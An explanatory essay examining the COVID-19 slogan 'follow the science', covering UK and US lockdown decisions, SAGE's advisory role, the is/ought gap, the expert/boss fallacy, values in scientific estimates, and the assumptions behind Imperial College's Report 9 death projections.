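# "Follow the science" and expert authority over value tradeoffs in COVID-19 policy

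## What did governments mean when they said they were following the science?

"Follow the science" became a political slogan in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers in the United Kingdom, governors in the United States and leaders elsewhere used it, or something close to it, to explain why they were closing schools and telling people to stay at home. The science they meant was mostly epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations. Epidemiologists could estimate how many people would catch the virus and how many would die under different policies, but not how much schooling, liberty or income a country ought to give up to prevent a death. The slogan obscured the difference between these two questions, and people still argue about whether politicians or their advisers were to blame for that.

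### From the first cases to the third lockdown

The virus reached Britain at the end of January 2020, and for six weeks the government did little to restrict daily life. The science writer Philip Ball (2021) says in *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* that its early plan was to slow the epidemic rather than stop it. On 12 March, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced that schools would stay open. He explained in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that, according to the scientific advice, closing them "could do more harm than good at this time".

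Then modelling studies suggested that the plan might lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths, and the government changed course within days. According to the Strathspey Herald's timeline, school closures were announced on 18 March for all pupils except the children of key workers, Johnson shut pubs, restaurants and gyms on 20 March, and he told the public to stay at home on 23 March. This was the UK's first lockdown, a legal order to stay at home and close most workplaces and venues.

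England reopened in stages over the summer. A few primary-school year groups went back on 1 June, pubs reopened on 4 July, and the remaining pupils returned in September, according to the Institute for Government's *Timeline of UK government coronavirus lockdowns and restrictions*. Infections rose again in the autumn, and scientists pressed for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Johnson held off until the end of October, when he announced a four-week lockdown for England, this time with schools open. A third lockdown began in the first week of January 2021 and closed the schools again until 8 March. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own rules and timetables. Ball writes that the second wave was considerably deadlier than the first. By the anniversary of the first lockdown, more than 120,000 people in the UK had died after testing positive, according to the BBC's *Covid-19* (2021).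 England lifted most of its remaining legal restrictions in July 2021.

In the United States, the decision to order people home fell mainly to state governors. California issued its order on 19 March 2020, and New York and Illinois followed the next day. *Coronavirus in the US* (Ortiz, 2020) counted at least 30 states with such orders by 1 April.

### What SAGE was for

British ministers got most of the science they said they were following from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. SAGE has no standing membership, so the government chooses participants to suit each emergency for which it convenes the group. According to the UK government's *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), it had convened SAGE eight times in the eleven years before COVID-19, most recently in August 2019, when a reservoir above a Derbyshire town was at risk of bursting.

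SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. Baroness Hallett, chair of the statutory UK Covid-19 Inquiry, records 105 meetings by February 2022, with more than 350 scientists taking part or contributing (*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, 2025). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired the meetings. Participants included epidemiologists, virologists, clinicians and behavioural scientists, and a sub-group of modellers produced most of the epidemic projections. After each meeting, the secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement, and Vallance and Whitty briefed ministers in person.

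Officials sent SAGE questions, which they called commissions. These came first from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee, and from May 2020 from a taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Officials asked, for example, how fast the virus was spreading, how many people might need a hospital bed, and what effect a measure would have if the public complied with it. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often wanted finer detail than the evidence could support, and the modellers struggled with requests to run very specific scenarios.

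Officials often failed to state clearly what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that his group spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because he could not tell whether ministers would accept such a radical step. His group was guessing at ministers' priorities to decide what to model.

Under the official remit on SAGE's *About us* page, the group advises only on scientific matters and does not make decisions or set policy. Neither SAGE nor its modellers were responsible for considering how the infection, or the measures against it, would affect the economy. Hallett found that the government created no equivalent body for economic advice; it relied on the Treasury. So when ministers spoke of "the science", they were referring largely to the work of people whom nobody had asked to estimate the economic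 cost of the measures or judge whether it was justified.

### Who used the slogan, and how often

Ball dates the British slogan to late February 2020, when ministers began repeating it to the press. Hallett reports that speakers used some version of it at 15 of the 30 press conferences the UK government held between 17 March and 17 April. The wording varied. On 12 March Johnson said that the government had been "guided by the science" at all stages. Four days later, in *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020), he described everything it did as "based scrupulously on the best scientific advice". The Conservative Party promised to be "led by the science". Ball writes that by the end of the summer ministers had switched to "listening to" the science, because they were by then visibly departing from their advisers' recommendations.

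Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, told the Inquiry that following the science was at the outset "the principal and foremost consideration", and called it "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". Leaders in Scotland and Wales used such language less. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, sometimes said she was following the science but grew uneasy with the phrase. In April 2020 she was already warning the public that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgements. Mark Drakeford, the first minister of Wales, tried to say that his decisions were "informed by" the science.

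American governors spoke similarly. When J. B. Pritzker of Illinois ordered residents to stay at home on 20 March 2020, he said, "My bedrock has been to rely upon science" (Rev transcript, *Governor J. B. Pritzker Issues "Shelter in Place" for All of Illinois*, 2020). In April the governors of California, Oregon and Washington agreed on a shared approach to reopening and promised, "Health outcomes and science – not politics – will guide these decisions" (Office of the Governor of California, *California, Oregon & Washington Announce Western States Pact*, 2020).

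Governments that said they were following the science had a receptive public. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (O'Connor, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) cites a US survey from February 2020 in which 69% of respondents wanted scientists to lead the response to the coming pandemic and 14% wanted politicians to. An American politician who knew of those results had good reason to appear alongside scientists.

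### Three readings

These phrases can mean at least three things about how the evidence is supposed to affect the decision, and it matters a good deal which one a listener hears.

In its weakest sense, "following the science" meant that ministers found out what the scientists knew before deciding. Almost any decision, including a terrible one, meets that standard.

A more demanding standard is that policy must not contradict the evidence. A government would fail it by keeping pubs open on the ground that COVID-19 was no worse than seasonal flu, a comparison Johnson rejected in his speech of 12 March. It would pass if it kept them open, admitted how many more people would probably die, and argued that the country should accept those deaths. Many people would find that argument callous, but it need not contradict the evidence.

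The strongest reading of the phrase is that the evidence leaves only one possible policy, so anyone who objects has misunderstood the facts. Henry McMaster, the governor of South Carolina, came close to this view when he issued a mandatory "home or work" order in April 2020. The Daily Beast quoted him as saying, "It is time according to the data, according to the science."

It is easy to slip from the weakest reading to the strongest because "follow" can mean keeping up with something, as in following the news, or obeying it, as in following orders. Suppose a minister says, "We've listened carefully to the scientists, and the science says the schools have to close." The sentence begins by reporting a consultation and ends by presenting the closure as a scientific finding. A parent who thinks the closure is a mistake then seems to be disputing the epidemiology, when she may accept every figure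 and care more about a term of school than the minister does.

The State of Illinois' *Gov. Pritzker Announces Statewide Stay At Home Order to Maximize COVID-19 Containment* (2020) makes the same shift from science to policy in writing. Its section headed "The Science" begins with the governor's consultations with experts, then describes what would happen to hospitals if the virus spread unchecked, and ends with the stay-at-home order.

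When asked afterwards, the people who had used the slogan mostly said they had intended the weakest reading. Peter Weir, Northern Ireland's education minister, told the Inquiry that scientific advice had been critical "while not dictating the decision". Johnson said he had seen the limits of the "mantra" as early as 28 February 2020, after a conversation with Whitty, because many decisions would involve moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. This testimony is weak evidence of what anybody meant in March 2020, because it was given years later to an inquiry that is apportioning blame.

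The record from the time partly supports this, though. Johnson said in a speech that he had been guided by the science. In the same speech, he reported advice that banning large sporting events would do little to slow the virus, but said he was considering a ban anyway because such events burdened public services. In the government's May 2020 explainer on SAGE, officials wrote that ministers were "not beholden" to the group and also weighed economic and social evidence.

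Most people got their idea of the policy from the daily press conferences, where the prime minister appeared with Whitty and Vallance on either side of him. Philo (2023), in *We need to start building up what's called herd immunity*, notes that these drew exceptionally large audiences, and that ministers described their policy sometimes as "based on the best scientific evidence" and sometimes as "just following the science". The word "just" strongly suggests that the science alone determined the policy. Hallett criticised the slogan for blurring advice with decision, and would have preferred "informed by the science".

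There was also reason to doubt the strongest reading at the time. In May 2020, the Next Web article *Coronavirus* (2020) pointed out that governments were adopting different policies while all claiming to follow the science. This is suggestive at best, because the virus had spread further in some countries than in others, and some governments may have misread the evidence. But they could also have read it equally well and had different priorities.

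### Value judgements and value weights

Choosing a policy from evidence requires a value judgement, a claim about what matters and how much, which measurement alone can't confirm. Suppose a girl who sings in a choir lives with her grandfather. The family's doctor tells them that if she keeps going to rehearsals through the winter, his chance of catching flu will rise from 5% to 8% (these figures are invented). Even if the doctor is exactly right, the family still has to decide whether a winter of singing is worth an extra three-percentage-point risk of flu.

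The girl's mother might stop the rehearsals over one extra chance in a hundred, while the grandfather, who likes to hear her practise, might accept ten. They agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions because they have different value weights, meaning how much of one good each would give up for some amount of another. In the pandemic, the choice was how much schooling, liberty and income to give up to protect lives and health.

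People often apply such weights without noticing. The philosopher John Dupré (2020), in *"Following the science" in the COVID-19 pandemic*, pointed out that hospital staff would hardly ever catch the virus at work if they all wore the pressurised suits used in the most secure laboratories. It would be absurd to say that science therefore required the suits. They would cost an enormous amount and make many jobs difficult or impossible, and almost everyone decides that these drawbacks outweigh the protection without realising they have made a tradeoff.

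The western governors stated a value judgement openly. The first principle in their pact was that residents' health "comes first", followed directly by the promise that science, not politics, would guide the decisions.

Pritzker's briefing is an even clearer case. He said he had asked every expert he consulted, "What action can I take to save the most lives?" Epidemiologists can try to answer that, and their answer was an immediate stay-at-home order. But Pritzker had set the value weights before any expert spoke, because he asked only about saving lives. He partly acknowledged this about a minute later, when he said that in some cases he was choosing between saving people's lives and saving their livelihoods. His reason for putting lives first was that "you can't have a livelihood if you don't have your life", which people can accept or reject without training in epidemiology.

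## Can evidence alone say which policy to choose?

Pritzker's experts could tell him how to save the most lives because he had already decided that lives came first. If he had asked them what Illinois ought to do, all things considered, they could not have answered from epidemiology alone. The argument for this has four premises:

1. From the evidence, researchers can estimate what will happen under each policy.
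2. The policies do better on different goods. Closing schools, for instance, prevents more deaths, while keeping them open preserves more education.
3. To rank such policies, somebody needs value weights.
4. The evidence contains no value weights.

It follows that the evidence alone can't rank the policies.

Researchers can also study how much weight people give to different values. Economists do something like this when they study how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Such studies measure how much people care about their safety, but a minister still has to make another value judgement about whether policy should follow those weights, and whose weights to use if pensioners and the parents of young children differ.

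### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers trace the idea behind the fourth premise to David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that statements about what is differ logically from statements about what ought to be done. People usually summarize this as "you can't derive an 'ought' from an 'is'." The philosopher Erik Angner gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can tell you that it will probably rain tomorrow, but whether you should take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

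People get from facts to a recommendation by relying on a principle about what should be done, such as "We should do whatever prevents the most deaths". Chappell (2021) calls this a "normative bridging principle" in *There's No Such Thing as "Following the Science"*. If everybody in a conversation assumes the same principle, nobody states it, and the recommendation seems to come straight from the science. Chappell gives the example of a Harvard epidemiologist who accused the US Food and Drug Administration of killing people by "not following the science" when it blocked rapid home tests for the virus. Chappell sympathised with the complaint but thought the agency's mistake was ethical, because regulators who knew exactly how accurate the tests were would still have had to decide which risks to accept.

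This doesn't imply that value judgements are matters of taste. There may well be a correct answer to how much schooling a country should give up to prevent a death, but we can't determine it from infection rates alone.

Anthony Fauci, President Biden's chief medical adviser, overlooked the gap in December 2021 when he told *The Atlantic* about the administration's commitment to "let scientific principles be the sole guide of what we do". The medical ethicist Franklin Miller objected to the word "sole" in *We can't just follow the science*. He pointed out that several European governments had the same evidence about the new Omicron variant and were bringing back lockdowns and vaccine passports, while the Biden administration did neither. Like the policy differences of 2020, this only suggests that evidence alone doesn't determine policy. But Fauci would have been wrong even if every government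 had made the same choice, because each would still have had to decide how much weight to give competing values.

The argument doesn't apply when one policy is better in some respect and worse in none. If opening a classroom window cut infections, cost nothing and bothered nobody, a headteacher could choose to open it without weighing one good against another. She would still be making a value judgement, that fewer infections are better than more, but nobody disputes it.

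Real policies rarely meet this standard exactly. Bernstein, Barnhill and Rieder (2021), in *How Should Governments Make COVID-19 Policy?*, describe mask mandates as a win-win because they save lives and help businesses stay open with very little downside. There is some downside, and Angner mentions that masks are a particular burden for people who are hard of hearing. Still, if masks work as well as Bernstein and his co-authors assume, almost any plausible weighting of values will favour the mandate, so a government can adopt it without settling whose weighting is right.

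Lockdowns are much harder to defend than mask mandates once values are discussed openly. In September 2020, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences convened a group of eight experts, all professors of medicine or biomedical science. The academy's secretary general said that economic consequences lay outside their brief. In their final report, they nevertheless concluded that Sweden should have made masks mandatory indoors, and they called lockdown a "success factor". Angner thinks they would have made a better case for masks if they had talked openly about values, because wearing a mask is such a small burden for most people. The same openness would have hurt their case for lockdown, which takes away a great deal of liberty and is far worse for a family in a cramped flat than for one with a garden.

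Some people argued in 2020 that lockdowns were good for the economy as well as for health, because frightened customers would stay at home anyway until the virus was under control. If they were right, a government didn't have to trade income against lives. Economists can settle whether they were right with evidence. But even a lockdown with no net economic loss would have reduced people's schooling and liberty.

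### Missing knowledge and missing authority

An epidemiologist who recommends a lockdown may not know what it will do to employment, mental health or children's reading. A government can fill this gap in knowledge by consulting more people. Bernstein, Barnhill and Rieder want advice from psychologists, social workers and economists. Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, likewise argue that the right response to the pandemic depended on many disciplines outside epidemiologists' expertise. The UK government had no economic counterpart to SAGE, but could have created one.

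The epidemiologist also has no right to decide for everybody else how much a death matters compared with a lost term of school, and more expertise would not confer that right. Even if a panel of every relevant specialist correctly predicted every effect of a lockdown, its members might still disagree about whether to impose one, because some of them, like some people in the rest of the population, care more about liberty than others do. If they voted, the result would reflect only the preferences of a few dozen unusually well-informed people.

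These two problems are easy to confuse because the complaint that ministers listened only to epidemiologists could be about either. Someone who makes it may want economists on the committee, or may want the committee to stop making the decisions.

Perhaps the panel should include ethicists. Levy and Savulescu point out that a government can treat people equally by giving the same weight to every life or to every year of life, and that these policies can lead to different decisions about a disease that mostly kills the old. An ethicist can make ministers aware of this choice and explain the arguments on each side. Philosophers dispute whether ethicists are also more likely than other people to choose correctly. Even if they are, that may not entitle them to choose for everyone.

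### The expert/boss fallacy

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that expertise does not give people authority, by which he means the moral power to require others to act. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what ought to be done. He replies "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to anyone who infers authority from expertise, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

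Patients let doctors make decisions for them, but a doctor's expertise alone does not normally give her the right to do so. A surgeon who is certain that you need an operation normally has to wait until you agree to it. Her right to operate comes mainly from your consent, and her expertise is your reason for giving it. Most citizens have never consented to their government's authority in this way, so it is tempting to justify that authority by expertise instead.

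Expertise gives someone a right to rule only if we add a premise like "whoever knows best what should be done may make the laws and enforce them", as Estlund explained in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006). If the Catholics happen to be right, this premise gives them a right to rule everybody, including people who have sensible reasons for doubting Catholicism. Hardly anyone outside the Church would accept that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when applied to economists. He argues instead that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, even mistaken ones. He excludes only unreasonable views, such as crazy or vicious ones.

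Caplan, unconvinced, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair challenge, since a majority orders people about just as much as a committee of experts would. Estlund answers that democracy has more to recommend it than numbers or fairness. If all that mattered were giving everyone an equal chance to affect the result, a coin toss would serve as well as an election and cost less.

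Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. A jailer should not release a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him, even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably reliable at separating the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, Estlund thinks democratic laws normally bind people because democracy makes better decisions than chance would and is a procedure that all reasonable people can accept. A committee of experts might make better laws, but reasonable people would disagree about who belongs on it.

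Much depends on which views count as reasonable, and Estlund leaves that largely open. Some readers will also ask why anyone should accept worse laws for the sake of a more acceptable procedure. This question reflects what Bernstein and colleagues call instrumentalism, the view that all that matters is getting the right answer or using the method most likely to produce it. They suspect that many people who said "science, not politics" held this view without noticing, though they admit that this is speculation. But even instrumentalists would have had little reason to put epidemiologists in charge, because training in epidemiology doesn't make anyone better at weighing a death against a term of school.

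Estlund's argument leaves room for experts to be in charge on other grounds. He says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be legitimate bosses. A parliament could presumably create some by passing a law that lets a health agency close schools, much as parliaments let central banks set interest rates. The agency would then get its authority from parliament. Sweden came fairly close to this in 2020. According to the philosopher Matthew Bennett's *Should I Do as I'm Told?* (2020), the government largely handed the response over to the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, although ministers remained formally responsible.

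### Believing scientists and doing as they recommend

Scientific advisers can recommend a policy but usually can't impose it, and governments that said they were following the science were asking the public to go along with those recommendations. Bennett argues that following such recommendations takes a different kind of trust from learning facts from scientists. Epistemic trust is believing something because someone has told you it is true, while recommendation trust is believing you should do something because someone has told you that you should.

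Epistemic trust is often reasonable even when you can't check the evidence. Bennett borrows the philosopher John Hardwig's principle that if you have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe something, you have good reason to believe it too. That is how people who have never studied biochemistry can know that penicillin treats infections.

The same principle fails for recommendations. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that if his heart stops outside hospital, resuscitation has a 20% chance of saving him. She then recommends that he sign a form refusing it, because she has seen too many patients suffer undignified deaths after failed attempts. Her experience may give her a good reason to recommend signing, but a patient who believes that life is worth preserving even if it means great suffering can accept the 20% figure and still have no reason to sign. Bennett therefore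 adds that to trust a recommendation, you need good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for thinking the action is in your interest, and your interests include the things you value.

A restaurant owner in April 2020 might have been sure that Chris Whitty was competent and honest, and might have believed every figure he gave. But to accept that her restaurant should stay shut merely because he recommended it, she would also have needed reason to think he cared about livelihoods like hers roughly as much as she did.

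The word "interest" suits a patient better than a citizen. Governments asked healthy young people to stay at home largely to protect others, and a student could think she ought to comply even if it did her no good. Bennett's condition is more plausible if it means that the adviser's values must fit the listener's, including her views about what she owes strangers.

Even on this reading, advisers in a divided country can't meet the condition for everybody. Bennett (2022) points out in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* that when some people put liberty first and others put health first, a policy that fits one group's values won't fit the other's. Scientists can't solve this by being more accurate or more open about their methods, because a restaurant owner who disagrees with their priorities may never have doubted their honesty. The philosopher Jonathan Birch responds to this difficulty by separating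 normatively light advice, which recommends no specific policy, from normatively heavy advice, which does.

### Values inside the science

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. This challenges the assumption made so far that they can estimate infections and deaths without making any. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, he said, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

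Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. One of his examples is a frozen lake. Suppose that the ice is 80% likely to hold, and that a skater thinks an afternoon's skating is exactly as good as a soaking is bad. If we score these outcomes as +1 and −1, the expected value of going out on the ice is

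0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6,

which is better than the zero she gets by staying on the bank, so she should skate. Now take someone who can't swim, and who considers falling in ten times as bad (this second skater is not in Jeffrey's paper). For him the expected value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2,

and he should stay off. Both skaters can get the 80% figure from the same ice expert, who needs to know nothing about their values.

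Jeffrey also doubted that a scientist could do what Rudner wanted. Suppose she is testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. How sure she should be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. People use general scientific findings for so many purposes that being wrong about them has no single set of consequences.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so has still made a value judgement. That doesn't follow, because someone can be 80% confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

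Heather Douglas endorses Rudner's reply, but she also has a more practical argument that is harder to answer. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she argues that scientists risk error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, as well as when they accept a hypothesis. Policymakers never hear about many of these choices. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

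A pathologist who sees an ambiguous slide in a dioxin study still has to classify it. If she and her colleagues miss too many tumours, dioxin will look safer than it is and the rules on it may be too weak. If they see tumours that aren't there, regulators may burden industry unnecessarily. This has mattered in practice, since Maine relied partly on an industry-sponsored re-evaluation when it weakened its water-quality standards. The pathologist could assign a probability to each slide, but she would then have to judge whether those probabilities were reliable enough to use. Douglas concludes that estimating the uncertainty moves the value judgement back a level without removing it.

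Epidemic modellers similarly had to make educated guesses in 2020, because they had little evidence about how well the British public would comply with restrictions. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that such guesses often reflect a sense, perhaps unconscious, of whether overestimating a policy's effects would be worse than underestimating them.

Jeffrey's proposal is still a good aim for an adviser. A minister who hears that a measure has a 70% chance of working has more left to decide than one who hears that it works. But Douglas is right that advisers can't keep all of their own values out of the number. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with the critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but maintains that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

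The facts apparently come with some values already mixed in, but that doesn't make it easier to derive a policy from them. The Philosophers' Magazine essay compares the mixture to a jam doughnut, an idea that makes sense only if jam and dough are different things. Douglas agrees, and says explicitly that Hume's rule still stands. She lets values influence how much evidence a scientist demands but not serve as evidence, so a pathologist may not report a tumour because she would like stricter regulation. (*Douglas on values* (2013) criticises her way of drawing this line as ambiguous.) A modeller who takes particular care not to underestimate deaths has still not worked out how much lost schooling is acceptable to prevent a death. If scientists' values do affect their estimates, the public has more reason to ask what those values are.

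### The case for deferring to experts

There is still a serious case for letting scientists lead in a pandemic, and the same essay explains it well, though it goes on to reject it. If you are driving to a hotel with a friend who knows the area, and she shouts "Turn left!" at a crossroads, it would be ridiculous to reply that it's your car and she should stick to the facts. You both want to get to the hotel, so she can save time by telling you what to do. Similarly, nearly everyone in 2020 wanted to prevent mass death, and epidemiologists knew better than ministers how to do it.

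This works as long as the shared goal is enough to settle the decision. Scientists who urged ministers to do something drastic in March 2020 relied on a value judgement that almost the whole country accepted. But people who agree on reducing deaths can still disagree about whether to close primary schools as well as pubs, or for how many weeks, because they want other things too. Sometimes the goal doesn't even settle whose life to save. Lavazza and Farina (2020), in *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic*, discuss limits on disabled people's access to life-saving treatment in the United States. They argue that experts who recommend such measures have to justify them publicly, as part of the political process, and can't rely on their expertise alone.

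Early in the pandemic, epidemiologists' knowledge was incomplete and uncertain. Policymakers might still have done well to take their advice, but they also needed to consider what would happen if it was wrong, and deciding how bad that would be is another value judgement.

Another reason to defer to scientists is that politicians have short-term motives. A minister may reopen shops too early because business leaders are pressing him to, and a commitment to follow the scientists would make it harder for him to give in. But political pressure can also push ministers to do too much. Levy and Savulescu compare governments to goalkeepers, who usually dive for a penalty even though they might save more by standing still, because people blame them less when they dive and miss. A government that expects more blame for underreacting than for overreacting has a similar incentive to lock down.

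Either way, scientists can only correct for these motives if ministers can't bypass them. *Authority and Expertise* argues that if experts get their authority from making up for other people's failings, those failings must not also keep people from obeying the experts. A minister who bends to lobbyists on policy may also bend to them in choosing his advisers or deciding when to ignore them. Ministers' bad motives are therefore a good reason to make them publish the advice they receive and to stop them from misreporting the facts. They would be a reason to let scientists set the value weights only if scientists' priorities were closer to the public's than those of elected politicians. That could be true in a badly broken democracy, but anyone who claims it would have to show it.

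Bennett accepts that an emergency may leave no time for lengthy public deliberation, and that governments may then need to let experts lead. Levy and Savulescu see a difficulty in knowing which experts to follow. They think non-experts should defer to settled science, such as that on vaccine safety, because researchers with different methods and biases have tested it for years. But the science of COVID-19 was a few months old when they were writing. Nobody knew what share of infected people would die, and eminent researchers disagreed about lockdowns.

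Levy and Savulescu doubt that a minister in this position can judge the dispute himself, or tell which side is more reliable when both have outstanding credentials. A compromise can be worse than either option, as when two doctors disagree about whether to prescribe antibiotics and the patient takes half a dose. So they reluctantly conclude that the least bad option is to rely on the country's established advisers, provided that the government chose them by a sound procedure.

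That seems right for a decision that must be made within days, and it excuses much of what ministers did in March 2020. It is a much weaker defence of what they did later. By the time the UK government closed England's schools again in January 2021, it had had nine months to ask people how much schooling they were willing to give up.

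## What did the epidemic models predict, and what did they leave out?

Weighing deaths against schooling required an estimate of how many people would die. In Britain, modellers at a handful of universities produced most of these estimates by simulating the epidemic under different policies. Their best-known figure, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, appeared a week before the first lockdown. The Treasury produced no comparable figure for what a lockdown would cost.

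### From contacts to deaths

A transmission model starts from how often people meet. Suppose an infected woman meets 12 people a day, has a 4% chance of infecting each of them, and stays infectious for five days (these figures are invented). On average she will infect

12 × 0.04 × 5 = 2.4 people.

The reproduction number, or R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2.4, an outbreak that starts with one person produces more than 6,000 new infections in its tenth round. With six and a half days between rounds, that takes about nine weeks.

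Restrictions lower R by reducing contacts. If everybody halves their contacts, R falls to 1.2 and the epidemic still grows, though more slowly. If they cut contacts by 60%, R falls to 0.96, and each round of infections is a little smaller than the one before.

If nobody changes their behavior, the epidemic keeps growing until too few people are left to sustain its growth. When each infected person initially infects 2.4 others on average (R = 2.4), growth stops once about 58% of the population is immune, because by then only one of those 2.4 people can still catch the virus. But many people are infectious at that point and go on infecting others, so the final share infected is well above 58%.

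Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, put it at 81%. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London also assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so a rough version of their calculation is

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths.

Their full model, which accounts for age, gives 510,000 deaths. To estimate hospital demand, they assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 30% of those would need critical care, which comes to about 700,000 critical-care patients. Most would fall ill within a few weeks of each other, so at the peak they would need 180,000 critical-care beds, while Great Britain could provide about 5,000.

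Much simpler arithmetic gives a similar death toll. The modeller John Edmunds (2020), in *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures*, started from the fact that about 7% of the UK population had caught the virus by September and about 50,000 people had died. If the virus spread through the other 93%, he wrote, around half a million more would die. (Scaling up his figures gives about 660,000 if every one of them caught it, so he presumably expected some to escape.)

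### Report 9

The Imperial team adapted a model they had built for pandemic flu. It simulates individuals and assigns them to households, schools and workplaces using data on family size, class size and commuting distance. In the model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. The team then added different combinations of five measures: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s, distancing for everybody, and closing schools and universities. For most of these, they had to guess how many people would comply. They assumed, for instance, that half of households would obey a quarantine.

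They compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping its growth, while suppression pushes R below 1 and keeps infections low until there is a vaccine. These are their results for Great Britain, with R starting at 2.4:

| Policy | Deaths | Peak critical-care beds | Distancing in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 | Never |
| Best mitigation | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | 4 months, over-70s only |
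| Suppression without school closures | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 | 68–87% of two years |
| Suppression with school closures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 | 71–78% of two years |

The ranges for suppression depend on the number of new critical-care cases a week at which the government imposes distancing, from 60 to 400. For the United States, the model projected 2.2 million deaths with no action and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation.

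These figures were much less certain than they looked in newspapers. The team's estimate of the fatality rate ran from 0.4% to 1.4%, which gives anything from 210,000 to 740,000 deaths in the rough calculation above. Ferguson and colleagues found that a lower fatality rate made little difference to which measures worked best. But the rate matters a great deal to whether the measures are worth the harm they do. A policy that prevents half of all deaths at any fatality rate prevents fewer of them when the rate is low, and somebody who would close schools to prevent 200,000 deaths might not close them to prevent 60,000.

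### Which outcomes the modellers counted

Report 9 stated near its start that it did not consider "the ethical or economic implications" of either strategy. Twelve pages later, it concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

It's hard to see how they could reach the second statement while keeping to the first. They argued that even the best mitigation would fill critical-care beds many times over. That rules out mitigation only if a policy must keep demand within hospital capacity, whatever else the country has to give up. Most people in March 2020 would have agreed with that requirement, so the team may not have noticed that it was a value judgement. They acknowledged that the social and economic effects of suppression would be "profound" and doubted that it could be kept up for long, but they didn't include those effects in their tables.

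The tables show part of a tradeoff. If a government closes schools and imposes distancing at 60 new critical-care cases a week instead of 400, about 30,000 fewer people die, and the measures stay in force for about seven more weeks over two years. Many people would readily accept that. The choice between strategies is harder. Compared with the best mitigation, suppression with school closures prevents more than 200,000 deaths but adds over a year of restrictions on the whole population. The model can estimate both the deaths and the restrictions, at least if we measure restrictions in weeks, but weighing them against each other takes a value judgement.

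The team chose to count deaths rather than lost years of life, which matters because they assumed that the virus would kill 9.3% of infected people over 80 and 0.002% of infected children under 10. They also chose assumptions about the measures that were "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". Heather Douglas had this sort of choice in mind when she argued that scientists' values affect their estimates. Assuming that mild measures work poorly lowers the risk of recommending too little but raises the risk of recommending too much. Not all of the team's choices were pessimistic, though, since the 510,000 deaths exclude anyone who would have died because hospitals were full.

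The modellers' guesses about politics also shaped what they studied. Edmunds hadn't known whether ministers would accept a lockdown, and Hallett quotes him as saying that the modelling committee as a whole was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". Ministers relied on the modellers to tell them their options, but the modellers left one out because they thought ministers would reject it.

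Even Report 9 did not include the policy that the government adopted a week later. In its strictest package, people reduced their contacts at work by only a quarter. The team mentioned "a complete lockdown" that also stops people going to work, but gave no figures for it.

### Scenarios mistaken for forecasts

Report 9 estimated that 510,000 people would die if nobody took precautions, a scenario it called unlikely. Because people did take precautions, a lower death toll doesn't by itself show that the estimate was wrong, as it would if the report had forecast 510,000 deaths.

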